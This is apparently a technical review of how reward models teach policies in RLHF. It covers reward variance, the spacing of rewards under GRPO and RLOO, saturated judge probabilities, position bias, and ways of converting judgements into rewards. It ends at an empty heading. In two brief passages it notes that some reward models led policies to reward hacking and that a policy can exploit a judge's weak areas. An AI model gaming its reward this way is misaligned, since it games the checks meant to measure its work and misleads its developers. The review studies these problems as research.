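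The two models are interchangeable in best-of-4 sampling because both select the same response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, but that there is no similar guarantee for policy-gradient training.

Which of the two models is the better teacher depends on how good the second-best response really is. If it's nearly as good as the best one, model 2 is discouraging good work. If it's mediocre, discouraging it may help, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show. They analyse simple policies in which, in the most basic case, each possible response has its own adjustable logit. Training changes each logit at a rate of

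probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

so a common response moves much faster than a rare one with a similar reward. Say the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and 79 bad ones earn −1 each. The policy writes the mediocre response 20% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, which makes the average reward −0.62. The mediocre response's logit then rises about 17.5 times as fast as the best response's, and the best response at first becomes less probable despite having the highest reward. If the reward model had instead given the mediocre response −1, only the best response would have been above average, and its probability would have risen from the start.

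Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the initial policy is unlikely enough to write the best response. A reward model that wrongly ranks a mediocre response among the worst can therefore train a policy faster than the true reward would. The delay is less of a problem when the mediocre and best responses are similar, because learning one helps the policy learn the other.

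### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues study a different effect of spacing, on how fast the policy can learn at all. The quantity that matters in their analysis is reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. For a prompt x, it is

Var(x) = average of (r(x, y) − average reward for x)²

where both averages run over responses y sampled from the policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. If a policy is equally likely to write each of the four responses above, model 1's reward variance is 1.25. Dividing all of its rewards by 1,000 would cut the variance by a factor of a million and leave the accuracy at 100%.

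Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts and measured for the policy at the start of training. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Because it gives only a minimum time, high variance makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee it.

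The case with one logit per response shows why low variance slows learning. The slope of the average reward in the direction of each logit is π(y) × (r(y) − average reward), where π(y) is the probability of response y. This is close to zero if the response is rare or if its reward is close to average, and when variance is low every response fits at least one of these descriptions. Squaring the slopes and adding them up gives

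Σ π(y)² (r(y) − average)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − average)² = Var(x)

because no probability is greater than 1. The overall slope is therefore at most the square root of the variance, and the landscape on which training tries to climb is nearly flat.

When the variance of the rewards is low, the slope starts out nearly flat. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't steepen quickly, because the quantities that control how fast it changes are small too. The policy therefore stays close to where it began, and its average reward barely changes, whichever reward function is used to measure it.

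A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to teach a policy, because accuracy doesn't limit how small the variance of the rewards can be. In the proof, such a model puts every response in the right order but gives them all nearly the same reward. A second model gives a reward of 1 to one good response and rewards near zero to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, the second model could get as few as 2% of the pairs right, yet it teaches quickly as long as the policy sometimes writes the good response. Razin and colleagues find that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, and they do not conclude that accurate models are bad teachers.

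The best reward model also depends on the policy, because how much the rewards vary depends on the responses the policy produces. A reward model that separates excellent essays from good ones but gives every weak essay the same low score could help a strong writer improve. A beginner who writes only weak essays would learn nothing from it.

### Testing the theory on language models

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using RLOO. They used scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They then trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. These models differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the policy itself rather than from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept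 its accuracy perfect but lowered its reward variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained with 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Trained with 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained with 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Trained with 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
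| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The team divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation across all prompts and responses before measuring the variance. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts. For ArmoRM, about three quarters of the variance is between prompts. RLOO can't use that part because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

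Training with the shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. It was 0.94 for a measure that averaged variance with accuracy on both kinds of response. This combination makes sense as a predictor because variance affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether it changes for the better.

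The negative correlation for accuracy comes from the shrunken model, which the team built to rank accurately but teach slowly. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It confirms that a perfect ranker can be a slow teacher, but it doesn't establish that variance matters more than accuracy among ordinary reward models.

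Variance was also a weaker predictor when the team repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

| Correlation with the gain in true reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
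| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

With only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Variance alone exceeds this only in the first row. The combined measure is the best predictor in every row, but it is weak in the last row, where the five trained models had similar variances, so variance could predict little.

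These results also cover only early training. Over six epochs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, and it could decline. Accuracy gives some protection against this. At the same level of true reward, policies trained with accurate reward models also stayed closer to the starting policy. All the preferences were simulated, and none of the policies was large.

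Slow learning can't explain every case where a good ranker trains a weak policy. Lai and colleagues trained policies with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. The training reward rose steadily with both judges, but only one of the policies kept improving.

### Does the argument hold for GRPO?

RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two responses per prompt, as in these experiments, each response's advantage is its reward minus the other's, so rewards a thousand times smaller give updates a thousand times smaller. GRPO cancels that kind of shrinking. If Razin and colleagues had used GRPO with the shrunken ArmoRM, its advantages would have been the same as those of the original on every prompt, apart from rounding. (This assumes that the KL penalty is separate from the reward. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward first, shrinking the reward gives the penalty more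 weight.)

The bound on training time doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because GRPO doesn't follow the slope of the average reward. But a perfect ranker can still be a poor teacher in GRPO because its scores are unevenly spaced, as in the example of the four responses.

GRPO also gets no signal when every response in a group receives the same reward. One of Razin and colleagues' proofs uses a reward model that gives 1 to a single good response and −1 to everything else. If a policy produces the good response once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain only rewards of −1. Ties are a particular problem for some generative judges.

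Noise does more harm when the gaps between rewards are small. Suppose a reward model compresses rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and small random errors change them to 0.004, 0, 0.002 and 0.001. GRPO then gives the worst response an advantage of 1.52 and the best one −0.51. The same errors would hardly affect the original rewards. With these errors, the reward model no longer ranks perfectly, and rescaling its rewards doesn't recover the lost information.

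Razin and colleagues used GRPO to train three small policies with four public reward models. Each cell in the table below gives the gain in true reward, with the reward variance in brackets.

| Reward model | Policy: Pythia-1B | Policy: Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Policy: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 (0.405) | 0.290 (0.500) | 0.150 (0.261) |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 (0.528) | 0.281 (0.562) | 0.159 (0.323) |
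| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 (0.544) | 0.274 (0.600) | 0.139 (0.299) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 (0.549) | 0.279 (0.644) | 0.140 (0.336) |

Higher variance did not bring a larger gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and the score it assigned rose the most or nearly the most during training, but it was the least accurate and never produced the best policy. With two of the three policies, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain. The best reward model varied with the policy, as the theory predicts, though the differences in the middle column of results are within the variation between runs. It also varied with the algorithm. For the fine-tuned Llama policy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best teacher with RLOO and nominally the worst with GRPO.

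However, these runs are a poor test of spacing because they also used two responses per prompt. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 1 and the other −1, no matter how far apart their rewards are. Spacing matters only in groups of three or more, such as the groups of eight in *RRC*.

Shang and colleagues provide better evidence that spacing matters in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints that a program could check, such as beginning the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The first ranks responses more finely, since it puts a response that meets one constraint above a response that meets neither. But when one constraint was much easier for the policy than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one with the first reward and learned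 both with the second.

This fits the theory that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses, but it isn't a general case against partial credit. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward both tended to work well. With some other pairs, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the policy almost never meets both constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

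### Do benchmark scores predict the quality of trained policies?

Since accuracy leaves out so much that affects training, it should predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies for it. For each proxy, they measured the policy's improvement as a share of the improvement available from the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. In both cases, reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

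According to Wen and colleagues, the difference arises because best-of-n sampling is more local and stable. A reward model's mistake on one prompt affects only the response to that prompt, whereas in PPO it changes parameters that the policy uses for every prompt. Best-of-n sampling also leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of responses.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained policies through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak area.

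The correlation of 0.77 doesn't conflict with the argument about spacing, because it was measured on policies trained with DPO. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 responses, and training used the top one and another from a randomly chosen rank. Only the order of the scores affected training, so accuracy was more likely to predict the result than it would be in PPO or GRPO. Even so, a 340-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 1172, about the same as the 1178 the model scored before DPO, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 1209.

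Malik and colleagues used the same reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. Nine of these models were reasonably accurate and closely matched to the policy in base model and training prompts. Among these nine, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and downstream performance was about 0.72 for best-of-16 sampling and −0.25 for PPO. All nine PPO policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy did harm. For each reward model, the team kept the best checkpoint from several training configurations, which may have hidden differences in speed or stability. Three reward models with much lower accuracy, between 6.1 and 42.0, did produce weaker policies.

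Shang and colleagues, in the most recent of these studies, found an even weaker relationship. They used RLOO to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so a mismatch between benchmark and training prompts can't explain the result. They report similar findings with GRPO.

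They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores some mistakes. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a bad response above a good one, but still below the average for the policy's responses. Training will usually discourage the bad response anyway, so the revised measure doesn't count the mistake. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help.

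### Accuracy on whose responses?

A benchmark score can also mislead because most benchmarks contain off-policy responses, which come from other models or from people. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores on-policy responses, meaning those written by the current policy. A reward model may rank one kind well and the other badly.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models. The one trained without any policy responses had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback's responses, at 76.2%, and the lowest on the policy's own, at 58.7%. The one trained only on policy responses had the reverse pattern, with 63.0% and 66.0%. A developer who chose by off-policy accuracy would therefore have picked the reward model that was least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this sort were poor teachers and tended to cause reward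 hacking.

Testing on the policy's own responses doesn't always make accuracy a better predictor of results. Wen and colleagues replaced the responses in RewardBench with responses from the policy they were training. The rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the variation between test sets. For best-of-n sampling, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. How good the responses were mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy was most informative for PPO on pairs of a very good and an average response, while pairs of an average and a poor response worked better for best-of-n sampling. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two also helped somewhat.

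Malik and colleagues found that matching the reward model to the policy had a large effect. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 on a set of standard tests before PPO. The table compares four of their 8-billion-parameter reward models, trained on preference data from Tulu, Skywork or both. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can't be compared across the two columns.

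| Reward model's base and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model built from Llama was the best of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The model in the last row was 23 points less accurate on RewardBench 2 but improved the policy by 6.1 points. The prompts also seem to matter, since in the third row PPO used prompts from the Tulu data but the reward model was trained only on Skywork data.

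The Llama-based reward model could evidently judge the starting policy's responses, at least on the test prompts. The 16 responses in the best-of-n test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based model chose among them better than any other reward model. Its failure in PPO therefore probably had another cause, such as the spacing of its scores or its judgement of the new responses that the policy began to write. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but they didn't test whether this caused the failure.

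A reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses can also fall during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a small simulation where each response is a point on a plane. The reward model ranked points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved elsewhere, and the true reward rose and then fell. After 200,000 samples, the researchers retrained the reward model with more weight on points the current policy was likely to choose, which made it more accurate near that policy. Repeating this process produced a nearly optimal policy in three rounds, while ordinary PPO with the original reward model stalled.

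## What is lost when a written judgement becomes a number?

GRPO's updates depend on the distances between rewards, but a written judgement contains no distances until a developer chooses a rule for turning it into a number. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues say the number should preserve both the order of the responses and the relative size of the gaps in quality between them. If rewards rose in a straight line with true quality, GRPO would compute the same advantages as it would from true quality, because it cancels any shift or change of scale. Developers usually use the probability of the preference token, a rating that the model writes for one response, or the outcome of a comparison with a reference response, but none of these has that straight-line relationship.

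### Certainty after written reasoning

By the time a model finishes its reasoning, the text has usually made clear which response it prefers, and the verdict token only repeats that conclusion. The token's probability then reflects how predictable the last word is, given the argument before it. Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise model on HelpSteer3 to reason and then label a response's quality, and used the probability of the positive label as the reward. Of these probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

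They attribute this to the reasoning, but they give no figures for the same model without it, so their test alone doesn't establish the cause. The test also used a pointwise model, whereas the generative models in their main experiments compared two responses.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) prompted language models to judge responses from RewardBench, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the possible judgements. The table gives the average standard deviation, with judgements rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

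| Judge and task | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, naming the better of two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better of two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The explanation narrowed the spread every time, but the size of the effect depended on the judge. Almost no uncertainty remained in GPT-4o's judgement after it explained a comparison, while a good deal remained in the smaller Llama model's. Song and colleagues found another sign that the reasoning largely determines the score. When GPT-5 read only the critiques written by their pointwise model, the scores it inferred had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's actual scores.

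Written reasoning isn't the only cause of probabilities close to 0 or 1. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judges answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response met a given criterion, without writing any reasoning first. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the log-odds of "Yes" were on average about 22 higher for responses that met a criterion than for those that didn't. If that gap were centred on zero, the log-odds would be 11 and −11, which correspond to probabilities within 0.00002 of 1 and 0. In one group of 24 judgements, 23 of the probabilities were practically 0 or 1.

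Reinforcement learning on verdicts is another reason to expect a judge's probabilities to be close to 0 or 1. Suppose a judge can tell only that response A has a 70% chance of matching the label, and it earns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. If it answers "A" with probability q, its average reward is 0.8q − 0.4, which is highest when q is 1. The ordinary language-model loss is lowest when q is 0.7. Reinforcement learning can't explain the extreme probabilities in *RRC*, because that model was trained with the ordinary loss.

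### Why confidence is not a margin

Extreme probabilities do more harm because they don't always reflect large differences in quality. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, a careful judge can be almost certain which is better, though the difference is tiny. The same judge may be only 60% sure which of two long proofs is valid, even though the other is worthless. The Bradley-Terry model relates probability to margin by assuming that choices become less predictable as two responses get closer in quality. That assumption fails when a judge reliably detects small differences.

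The AI company Reflection ran into this problem while training a large open-weight model. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the preference logits saturated and gave "near-maximal reward for marginal or no quality differences".

GRPO can make saturation worse. Suppose a policy writes four responses of clearly different quality, and all of them beat the reference.

| Response | Probability of beating the reference | GRPO advantage | Advantage if log-odds are the reward |
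|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.998 | −0.30 | −0.52 |
| C | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.997 | −1.51 | −1.38 |

Saturation can amplify noise as well as remove signal. The gap of 0.002 between A and D pushes the policy as strongly as a gap of 2 would if the other gaps grew in proportion. If the third decimal is mostly noise, D could easily be the best of the four, and training would still discourage it at full strength. Log-odds barely help, because they stretch the same unreliable digits. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would give all four responses a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

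The noise matters much less when one response in the group scores far below the rest. If D had a probability of 0.002, it would get an advantage of −1.73 and the other three would get about 0.58 each. Training would correctly discourage D, but it would reinforce the other three about equally.

### Ratings that bunch together

Pointwise ratings do not fully avoid the problem. A model can write 6 for a decent answer and 9 for an excellent one, but in practice judges use only a few of the available ratings. Song and colleagues let their model score responses from 0.0 to 10.0, but its 32-billion-parameter version gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, with rates ranging from 5.0% on RewardBench to 11.3% on a set of human preferences.

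A finer scale doesn't reliably prevent ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of RewardBench pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24%.

Reflection also tried pointwise scores, but the scores within each group of responses spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO would undo a uniform compression when it divides by the standard deviation, but having fewer distinct scores still does harm. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, a quarter of the range might contain only 7, 8 and 9. With eight responses and three possible scores, at least seven of the 28 pairs must tie. Any random error in a score is also larger relative to the remaining gaps between scores.

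Compression matters even more when the reward has another component, such as the penalty on long responses that Reflection subtracted from its judge's reward. Suppose a judge gives four responses the same score and their length penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. GRPO turns these differences into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the prompt trains the policy only to write shorter responses.

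Ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search the web and write research reports. They first had a judge score each criterion 0 if it was not satisfied, 0.5 if it was partly satisfied and 1 if it was satisfied. The score was nearly 1 in about half of the cases, which made good and poor reports very hard to tell apart. Xie and colleagues suspect that a judge tends to be generous when it has nothing to compare a report against. The criteria may also have been too easy to satisfy.

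Half of the scores are near 1, but the share of useless groups depends on how those scores are spread across prompts. If scores were independent, all eight responses in a group would score near 1 only 0.4% of the time. But responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so an easy question may well produce eight scores near 1.

### A reference that is too strong or too weak

A simple verdict against one reference response shows only whether the sampled response is better or worse. If every response in a group beats the reference, or every response loses to it, the verdicts are identical and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

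| Chance of beating the reference | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 97% | 78% |

When Xie and colleagues abandoned pointwise scoring, they had a stronger teacher model write a report on each question and a judge compare the agent's report with it. The agent received 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. At first the agent was well behind the teacher, so the judge nearly always returned "lose" and the reward was unusable.

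Reflection had the opposite problem. When a weak model wrote the anchors, the rewards were saturated from the start. Anchors from mid-sized models worked at first, but the policy had surpassed them by the end of training. For each prompt, Reflection therefore checked answers from several models in a fixed order and kept the first with no factual errors or outdated information detected. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed.

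*GRAM* and *RRC* use the policy's own greedy answer as the reference, so the reference changes automatically as the policy does. Wang and colleagues object that the same response then earns less as the reference improves. This objection is weaker than it seems for GRPO, because a drop that affects a whole group equally cancels out unless it pushes some responses into the flat end of the scale.

Reflection also measured how the spread of rewards affects learning. In its model of training, a reward rises at a rate of

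learning constant × standard deviation of rewards within a group

so a reward that is the same for every response stops rising. Reflection fitted the constant on a single run and used it to predict gains for different components of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, against 0.46 for predictions based only on how high the reward could go. These are gains in the training reward rather than in quality as people see it, but they show that lost spread has a real cost.

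Both teams kept a single reference and made the comparison finer. Reflection's judge applies nine criteria, such as correctness, focus and tone, and returns one of five levels from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which become rewards from 0 to 1. In *QUEST*, the judge reads both reports together and rates each of them from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average gives each report a score J between 0 and 1, and the comparison becomes

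J(agent's report) / (J(agent's report) + J(reference report))

A ratio of 0.5 or more earns the full reward of 1. Just below 0.5 the reward is 0.75, and it falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 as the ratio drops below 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425. For example, if a reference scores 0.80 and three agent reports score 0.76, 0.72 and 0.60, the old rule would have given all three reports 0 because they score below the reference. Their ratios are 0.487, 0.474 and 0.429, so their rewards are now 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

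Both teams reduced a detailed comparison to five levels, which discards information. Xie and colleagues say the steps make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in the score. Two reports that differ by a meaningless amount will usually get the same reward, so GRPO can't magnify the difference. Near a boundary, however, a tiny difference can still change the reward. Ratios of 0.474 and 0.476, for example, earn 0.5 and 0.75.

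Reflection reports that graded verdicts beat both pointwise scores and preference logits, but gives no figures. *QUEST* describes its failed attempts as preliminary and reports no training runs that differ only in the reward format. The failures are well documented, but it is not known how much policy quality the better formats recovered.

### Position and chance

Position bias also distorts rewards, and *RRC* places responses at random, which leaves the bias in each reward. Suppose the bias shifts the log-odds by 2, so that a response with a 0.73 probability of beating the reference is scored 0.95 in the favoured position and 0.27 in the other. If two of three equally good responses land in the favoured position, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 each and the third −1.41, so training discourages the third response only because of its random placement.

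Reflection instead fixes the reference's position for each prompt, so every response in a group gets the same bias. The bias then cancels exactly if the reward is the log-odds, but only partly if it is a probability. Suppose three responses have unbiased log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. If the bias adds 2 to each, their probabilities are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, and the middle response gets an advantage of 0.33. If the bias subtracts 2 from each, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, and the middle response gets an advantage of −0.17. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the position of the reference determines whether training encourages or discourages the middle response.

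Developers can also train the bias out of the judge. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of judgements on the same content after changing features such as answer order, length and formatting. It then used GRPO to reward agreement between the judge's ratings and its direct comparisons of the same answers. Over all of training, the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement was 1.1 points lower without the stage against bias and 2.3 points lower without the stage for consistency. These figures measure judging, so they don't show how much a policy trained with this judge would improve.

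Randomness in the written reasoning adds another kind of error. A judge might favour a certain response over the reference in 80% of its attempts, but always give a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. If a group contains eight responses of exactly this quality, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them receives 0.01. When exactly one does, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. Saturation makes such errors more harmful because the probability is just as extreme when the judge is wrong.

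### Does it help to omit the reasoning?

If reasoning drives a judge's probabilities to extremes, the simplest fix is to ask for the verdict without an explanation. This often works for ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on two benchmarks and found that, when they used the whole distribution of ratings, judging without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explanations mostly helped when judges had to choose the better of two responses. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, although GPT-4o's rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. A small judge apparently needs to work through a comparison, and skipping that step hurts its accuracy more than a wider spread of probabilities helps.

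Song and colleagues found that critiques also helped ratings. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 74.0% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it wrote critiques and 71.6% when they trained it to give only a score. This needn't conflict with the results for the other judges, because Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach their model to write useful critiques, while the other judges only followed a prompt asking for a brief explanation.

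*RRC* found that removing the reasoning made little overall difference in reinforcement learning. Saturation after reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lost advantage, unless removing the reasoning also made the verdicts less accurate and this cancelled the benefit of less saturation.

### Using the whole distribution

A judge that writes "8" may have been nearly certain of it or may have almost written "5". *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only the most likely rating maps different states of belief to the same score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9, and another a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 5. Both responses get an 8. The proposed repair is the expected rating, which multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the products:

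- first response: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4
- second response: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected judgement was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the pairs that GPT-4o's most likely ratings had tied, the expected ratings were 72% accurate, compared with 50% for chance.

This repair depends on the judge still spreading its probability over more than one rating. On RewardBench, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with expected ratings, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely ratings. Expected ratings still helped a little after an explanation, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.4%. The small differences that remain after an explanation therefore aren't all noise, at least for ratings. These tests all measure accuracy, so how well expected ratings would train a policy is still unknown.

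### Averaging repeated judgements

When a judge's reasoning varies between attempts, averaging its scores can recover uncertainty that the individual scores don't show. A judge that gives 0.99 in four attempts out of five and 0.01 in the fifth averages 0.79, which reflects its uncertainty much better than either score alone.

Song and colleagues averaged several scores for each response from their 32-billion-parameter model.

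| Scores averaged | Tied pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

They attribute much of the improvement to fewer ties. A tie counts as half right, so even if averaging had resolved every tie correctly, accuracy would have risen by less than 4 points. The actual gain was 4.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong orderings.

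Averaging also helped in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with one score per response reached 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, and one trained with four reached 56.6%. In *RRC*, however, averaging brought no gain on AlpacaEval2. Keeping only the majority verdict scored 2.7 points higher there, and it beat averaging on all four reported benchmarks.

A majority vote discards the difference between a narrow win and a unanimous one, so averaging should have preserved margins better. Majority voting may have done better because GRPO inflates the small chance differences between the averages of equally good responses. A majority vote would usually give such responses the same verdict and leave the policy unchanged. The team didn't test this explanation, and with one run per method, the gap could also be due to chance.

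### Changing only the formula

The experiment by Fan and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the way judgements are converted into a reward matters, because it changed the conversion formula while keeping the judge and its judgements the same. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged whether each response met each criterion. The reward averaged one of three quantities across the criteria: the log-odds of "Yes", the probability of "Yes", or the log-odds with extreme values cut off.

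Dual-center clipping, their method for cutting off the extremes, first sorts the log-odds scores for a group of responses. It splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps the scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that one. Scores between the medians stay the same.

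Suppose one response has log-odds of 6, 5 and −4 on three criteria, so that it apparently meets two of them, and another has 20, −5 and −6, so that it apparently meets one. The second response has the higher average, 3.00 against 2.33, because of a single extreme score. The median of the positive scores is 6 and the median of the negative scores is −5. Clipping all scores to the range between these medians leaves the first response unchanged and turns the second into 6, −5 and −5. The second response's average falls to −1.33, so the first now ranks higher.

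The table shows results on WritingBench, where another model scores the policy's writing. It also shows the share of pairs that each formula ordered correctly in a separate ranking test with the same judge.

| Reward | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 43.3 |
| Log-odds | 93.4 | 45.8 |
| Probability | 93.2 | 48.5 |
| Clipped log-odds | 94.0 | 52.2 |

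The three formulas ordered responses almost equally well, but training with clipped log-odds improved the policy three and a half times as much as training with raw log-odds. Fan and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were below half a point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the ranking test used responses from a different model, and the formulas may differ more on the policy's own responses. An average over about 30 criteria also has many more possible values than a single overall verdict. Clipping could do little for a single saturated probability, because there are no other scores whose influence it could restore.

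### Training a model to give comparable scores

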